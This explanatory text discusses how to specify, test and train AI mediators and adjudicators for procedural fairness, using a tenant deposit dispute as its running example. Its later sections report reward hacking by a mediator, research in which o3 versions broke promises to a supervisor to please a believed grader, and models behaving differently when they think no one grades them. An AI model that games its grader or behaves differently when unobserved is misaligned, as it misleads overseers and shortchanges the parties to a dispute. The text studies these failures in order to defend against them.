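Developers can make an AI system's procedure fairer by building fair steps into the software or by training the model to behave fairly. Either way, they first have to write requirements that somebody can check. Some parts of procedural justice are easy to check, some take an experiment, and a few depend on human judgement.

### Three ways to check a procedure

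Software can check some requirements against the case record, such as whether both parties received every document five days before the decision or whether the award mentions each claim. These rule checks cost almost nothing to run and can cover every case.

An experiment is necessary when the record cannot show what would have happened otherwise. The tests for voice and neutrality therefore change the case file and rerun the case.

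Assessing whether a system treats people with dignity takes judgement. A developer can ban insults and require the system to get a tenant's name right, but a letter that follows both rules can still be contemptuous. Somebody has to read the letter to tell, and readers will sometimes disagree.

A single aim may need all three checks. Suppose the tenant argues that the move-in inventory already listed the burn on the counter. A rule can check that the award mentions the inventory, but an award that says only "inventory noted, claim rejected" would pass. An experiment can show whether pointing out such an entry ever changes an award, and a reader can judge whether the award actually answers the tenant's argument.

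Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, propose turning the requirements of a fair trial into engineering tests. They group the requirements into procedural values such as transparency, rules of legal reasoning, rules of evidence, and technical properties such as logging. For one area of law at a time, developers would turn each requirement into a design obligation with its own test, and deploy the system only if it reached a minimum score on every test. The proposal is a sketch of a research programme, and they suggest starting with something like small consumer claims.

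Their example of the burden of proof shows how a legal idea can become a test. A judge has to decide a case even when the evidence is too weak to show what happened. An AI adjudicator must therefore be able to find a fact "unproven" and apply the rule about who loses as a result. An evaluator can test this by removing the landlord's evidence about the counter and checking that the tenant gets that $500 back, since the tenant doesn't have to disprove the damage. Linna and Linna suggest using the model's numerical confidence to detect weak evidence, but warn that those numbers may reflect biases in its training data.

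### A specification for the deposit case

The table sets out a short specification for a platform that decides deposit claims, with scores for two invented systems. System A is more accurate, and System B has the fairer process.

| Requirement | How to check it | Minimum | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The award is correct | Compare with answers that independent lawyers agree on | 85% | 96% | 91% |
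| Each party gets the other's documents five days before the decision | Rule | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| The reasons address every claim | Rule | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| The system corrects its mistake when a party points out the fact it missed | Experiment | 80% | 50% | 85% |
| The award stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes | Experiment | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Independent readers find the letter to the loser respectful | Judgement | 90% | 86% | 95% |

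One way to compare the systems is to treat process as a weighted term. The five process scores average 83 for System A and 95 for System B. If accuracy has weight w,

total = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × process average.

System B scores higher when w = 0.5 (93.0 to 89.5), but System A scores higher when w = 0.8 (93.4 to 91.8). They tie when w = 12/17, or about 0.71.

That tie depends on which requirements are on the list. An evaluator might reasonably remove the one about correcting mistakes, because it partly measures accuracy and so counts accuracy twice. The process averages would then be 91.25 and 97.5, and System A would win whenever w was above 0.56. Two evaluators who both gave accuracy a weight of 0.65 could therefore choose different systems.

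An evaluator could instead treat each process requirement as a minimum, as in Solum's lexical order, and compare accuracy only among the systems that meet them all. System A misses four of the five process minimums, so System B wins at any value of w. If System A's developer fixed those failures without losing accuracy, System A would win. If the platform raised the accuracy minimum to 95 per cent, System B would fail too and neither could be used.

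A minimum makes most sense where meeting it doesn't reduce accuracy. Sending the tenant the landlord's documents won't make the award worse, and correct awards in other cases don't help a tenant who never saw the evidence. A weighted total would let System A make up for that failure by deciding other cases well. Minimums for experimental results are more arbitrary, since a system that corrects 79 per cent of its mistakes is hardly different from one that corrects 80 per cent.

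Strict minimums can also leave people worse off if the only alternative is a court that most tenants can't afford to use. The platform should therefore compare each system with both the specification and the options tenants and landlords have now.

### Training a mediator to reach settlements

Training requires a reward, a score for each thing the model does. ProMediAgent, the mediator Wei and colleagues trained for their benchmark of Chinese disputes, shows that the result depends heavily on what the reward measures.

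The system uses a small model, the planner, to pick one of 11 strategies each time the mediator speaks, and a larger language model to write the message. The strategies include asking what happened, explaining the law, praising the parties, bringing in friends or relatives, and "strategic ambiguity", or playing down the question of who was right.

The researchers trained only the planner, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to choose the strategy labelled in the reconstructed transcripts of real mediations. In reinforcement learning, it trained on 1,000 simulated disputes. After the mediator spoke, a language model answered a multiple-choice question about whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been resolved. The researchers converted several of these answers to numbers and averaged them to get the reward, r.

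An algorithm called REINFORCE then made strategies more likely if high rewards followed them. For a strategy σ chosen at turn t, after conversation C, it adds up the rewards from that turn onwards:

G = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

It then changes the planner's internal settings, θ, by a small step of size α:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(σ | C),

where π(σ | C) is the probability of choosing that strategy. (The paper prints a minus sign, which taken literally would make successful strategies rarer.) With γ set at 0.999, a reward ten turns later counts 99 per cent as much as an immediate one, so a strategy gets credit for a settlement long afterwards.

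| Version of ProMediAgent | Disputes settled | Average movement towards acceptance (MAD) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.9% | 0.80 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.9% | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Reinforcement learning added 14 percentage points to the settlement rate but hardly changed the parties' average movement. Wei and colleagues explain that the reward contained no explicit information about that movement.

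The settlement rate may also overstate the improvement, because the same kind of model that supplied the reward also classified disputes as resolved or unresolved. The planner could have become better at mediation, at producing conversations that this model classifies as resolved, or both. Short-cut resolutions exploited the same reward model. In the dispute over Mr Li's cats, the ChatGPT-based mediator (not ProMediAgent) left his payment unsettled but still got the full final reward of 1.0.

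The reward doesn't depend directly on whether the mediator was fair. If telling the tenant "there's no need to dwell on who's right or wrong" produces a settlement faster than explaining the rule on ordinary wear, training will make that response more common. Asking for the tenant's side of the story becomes more common only if it also leads to settlements. A mediator could earn the same reward by pressing either the tenant or the landlord, so the reward gives it no incentive to treat them evenly.

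### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind trained a different kind of mediator on the reactions of real people. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements that a group with opposing political views can endorse (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

In a typical session, about five people in Britain privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. Another, the "personalised reward model", predicted how each person would rank the drafts from that person's opinion. The system then used the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election, giving everyone an equal vote and using a counting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

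The participants ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants ranked those too. The developers had trained the reward model on rankings from earlier participants, and the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants, whom the researchers had given instructions and offered a generous bonus for winning statements, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

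The evidence about fairness is mixed. According to the article's summary, outside judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, they rated its statements as less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority view.

The round of criticism is the part most relevant to voice. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time, but they might have liked anything that came after they had made an effort. To rule this out, the researchers had 245 new participants write criticisms and then compare statements the machine generated with and without them. Participants ranked the statements generated with their criticisms higher. This input-change test with real participants shows that their words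 improved the result on average, but not that every participant had some influence.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms. The increase is a failure of neutrality if neutrality requires strictly proportional weight, but a mediator might reasonably respond more to the people whom the first draft had satisfied least.

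| Part of process | ProMediAgent | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Rewarded only if listening helps produce a settlement | Partly rewarded, since predicted approval depends on what each person wrote |
| Neutrality | Not rewarded | Partly built in through equal votes |
| Respect | Not rewarded | Rewarded only if it makes people endorse the statement |
| Reasons | Not rewarded | Rewarded only if they make people endorse the statement |

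Equal votes are fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn in a later article, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), that the reward model may misjudge people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes. This would give a tenant who writes badly a way to be heard that doesn't depend on better training.

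A vote is also little help with only two people, since a landlord and tenant may rank every draft in opposite order. An earlier version of the machine scored how much each person would like a draft and combined the scores in different ways. Suppose one settlement scores 9 with the landlord and 3 with the tenant, and another scores 5 and 6. Adding the scores favours the first settlement by 12 to 11, while maximising the lower score favours the second. A developer has to choose between these rules before training, and the choice affects how much a mediator can gain by pleasing one side.

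Critics object to treating agreement as the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement and limits people to writing and rating opinions in private exchanges with a machine. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises problems with machine-generated consensus, including the kind of agreement it produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also thinks the design is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not argue that discussion should be organised to reach consensus.

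The objection to agreement is weaker for mediation, where people usually want to settle. But the objection to privacy still applies fully, because participants never addressed one another. A tenant in a similar process might never get to answer the landlord's account of the burn.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the machine was judged by the same outcomes it was built to produce. This is true of endorsement, which was both the training target and a main result. It is less true of the finding that groups became less divided, because the developers did not train the machine to change opinions, and groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge.

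Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may also have trusted the machine as objective because they misunderstood how it ranked statements, according to a summary of their response in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. Tessler and colleagues themselves say that someone might endorse a statement because the process seemed fair, without fully agreeing with it. If so, the reward already includes some perceived fairness along with agreement, and training cannot separate the two.

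### Rewards from written criteria

A developer who wants to reward fairness more directly can write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the model's output. In the deposit case, an LLM judge might give one point if the mediator asked both parties what they wanted, another if it passed on the tenant's argument accurately, and so on. The total becomes the reward. Li and colleagues used their lists of principles only to evaluate replies to Reddit quarrels, but the same lists could be used to compute a reward.

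A long rubric does not guarantee detailed feedback. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), an LLM judge compared moral arguments on 15 dimensions of quality and gave verdicts on three broad aspects and on overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. The judge agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another, or better. But when it clearly favoured one argument overall, it favoured the other on any given aspect in at most 1.2 per cent of pairs.

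The separate verdicts may have matched because good arguments tend to be good in every way, or because the judge based each one on the same overall impression. A rubric for mediation would have the second problem if politeness and fluency earned a transcript high marks for neutrality as well as respect. A developer could test for this before training by giving the judge courteous but one-sided transcripts and checking that only the neutrality score falls.

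The training in that study also changed the models' writing style. Of 101 stylistic features, 58 moved in the same direction in all three training runs. This shows that rewarding the quality of an argument can consistently change its style too, though it doesn't mean the arguments got worse. The study's title calls the resulting models "decisive but pliable", which would be a bad combination in an adjudicator.

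A rubric also has to combine its criteria, and the choice between weights and minimums returns. If the reward is a weighted sum, the model can learn to skip the criterion that is hardest to meet and collect points elsewhere. A developer could instead give no reward unless the system has met every minimum:

reward = correctness × (1 if every minimum is met, otherwise 0).

This removes the trade-off, but an untrained model might fail at least one minimum in every practice case, score zero each time and learn nothing. The developer could start by giving partial credit and stop once the model often meets every minimum.

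### Work that trains for neutrality

Some recent research trains models directly for one part of neutrality. People's preferences contain biases, which reward models learn and pass on to the language models they train. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by constraining the reward model to meet a formal standard of fairness, such as demographic parity, equalized odds or counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires, roughly, that a score would be the same if the person had belonged to a different group.

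Counterfactual fairness is close to the swap test for neutrality. A counterfactually fair reward model would give an award the same score whatever the tenant's ethnic group. Choi and colleagues prove that fairness in the reward carries over to the model trained on it, and they describe the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But the standard covers only the characteristics the developer chooses, and a system could meet it without ever showing either party the other's evidence.

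*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model reasons through the same decision several times and a separately trained model scores each piece of reasoning for bias. The system gives the biased ones less weight when it combines the answers. This made decisions fairer in tasks such as predicting whether people would reoffend, with no loss of accuracy. However, the second model scores only the written reasoning, so it could miss the influence of a landlord's letterhead that the reasoning didn't mention.

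"Fair" can also refer to outcomes in this literature. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the mediator is a program that chooses which of several software agents will lead, and it is trained to maximise the fairness of the agents' expected rewards. Such a program could divide a deposit evenly without hearing from anyone.

None of these projects trains a system on legal procedure, or on procedural justice as such, with a reward for hearing both sides, treating them evenly and giving true reasons. Other developers may have tried, since it would be easy to add a line about hearing both sides to a rubric. It is harder to know what a model would learn from that line.

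### Learning to seem fair

The main objection to training a system on ratings of perceived fairness is that it would become good at seeming fair, whether or not it is. The training would reward whatever raises the ratings. Flattery raises them, as the experiments on sycophantic models showed, and so would a warm letter about photographs the system never opened.

A better rubric may not remove the danger, because a model can learn to do what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

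The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of a saved version of OpenAI's o3 and trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

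The researchers did this with versions from early and late in the same reinforcement learning run, which was meant to raise capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
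| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward. The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 later on. A reader who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest, because it broke fewer promises there.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership, although the strength of the trend varied across evaluations. Their sensitivity to conflicts without a grader changed comparatively little.

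These results come from coding tasks, and the researchers expect reward-seeking to depend on the setting. They also cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the invented documents favoured the grader. The experiments therefore leave open whether a mediator trained on fairness ratings would behave this way, but they do show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, even when nobody intends it.

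An AI mediator with the same problem might ask the tenant thoughtful questions because the grader awards points for them, then propose the terms it would have proposed anyway. It might also stop asking when it has reason to think nobody is grading. More training of the same kind might not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences already gets full marks.

How serious this is depends on the requirement. If the grader checks the delivery log and the model cannot alter it, the model must send the documents to earn the reward. Its motive then hardly matters to the tenant, at least while the checks continue. If the grader is a satisfaction survey or an LLM judge reading a transcript, a model can earn the reward by only appearing to meet the requirement.

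### Tests and rules outside the reward

Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of training. They might train an adjudicator on pairs of files that differ only in names and letterheads, then test it on pairs that differ only in occupation or grammar. If the award stays the same for 99 per cent of the changes used in training but only 88 per cent of the reserved ones, the model has learned to ignore the kinds of detail varied in training rather than irrelevant details in general. The added-argument test, in which a party points out something the system missed, also needs reserved cases, since a high score on cases used in training may mean only that the model recognises them.

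The reserved cases also need to look real. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between the grader and the user was a test and sided with the user. An evaluator of a dispute platform could avoid obvious tests by taking closed cases, changing one fact in each and submitting them through the ordinary intake form.

A developer could also use a separate grader for each party. One would score, from the tenant's position, whether the mediator dealt with the tenant's concerns, and the other would do the same for the landlord. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, the mediator could not gain by pleasing one side at the other's expense.

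Separate graders do not catch private flattery, however, because both may give top marks to a mediator that tells each side it is right. Only a reader who sees both sets of messages can catch this. LLM judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so using two copies of the same model adds less protection than it appears to.

Audits of losing parties can catch failures that graders miss. The auditor should choose losers at random instead of waiting for complaints, because some people who were never heard will be content and won't complain. Suppose an auditor examines 200 losing cases. Sixty of the losers say the system ignored their evidence, and the auditor confirms this for 12 of them by checking records and rerunning cases. Among the 140 who did not complain, the auditor finds another 10 whose evidence was ignored. An audit based on complaints would have missed 10 of the 22 failures.

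It is safer for the developer to use audit results to repair the system, and then audit a fresh sample in a different way, than to turn the results into a reward. Rewarding the model for good audit results would probably improve the next set, but the model might learn what auditors look for, and the audit would stop being independent evidence.

The most dependable protections need no training. Ordinary software can block an award until both parties have received every document and had time to reply. It can also remove letterheads, and run each case with the parties in both orders to compare the results. These rules apply even if the model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. Equal voting in the Habermas Machine is one such rule, since the model cannot learn to give one participant two votes.

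Linna and Linna describe a design for small claims that extends this idea to the decision itself. A language model extracts the facts from the parties' documents, with a source and a confidence score for each. The system then applies written legal rules to determine the result and records the rules and facts it used. Contradictory or uncertain facts go to a person. An explanation based on this record would be more trustworthy than a model's account of its own reasoning, because the recorded rules actually produced the award.

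The model would still have to interpret the photographs, and a letterhead could affect its interpretation if nobody had removed it. The rules would also be hard to apply to "ordinary wear". A table could list how quickly a carpet loses its value, but someone has to decide whether a mark on the floor is a scuff or a gouge. No table can supply the question that gets the tenant to mention the plumber who used the kitchen. A model may have to learn to ask it, and it is best rewarded for this when the answer leads to a corrected award, since a mediator or adjudicator cannot earn that reward just by sounding interested.
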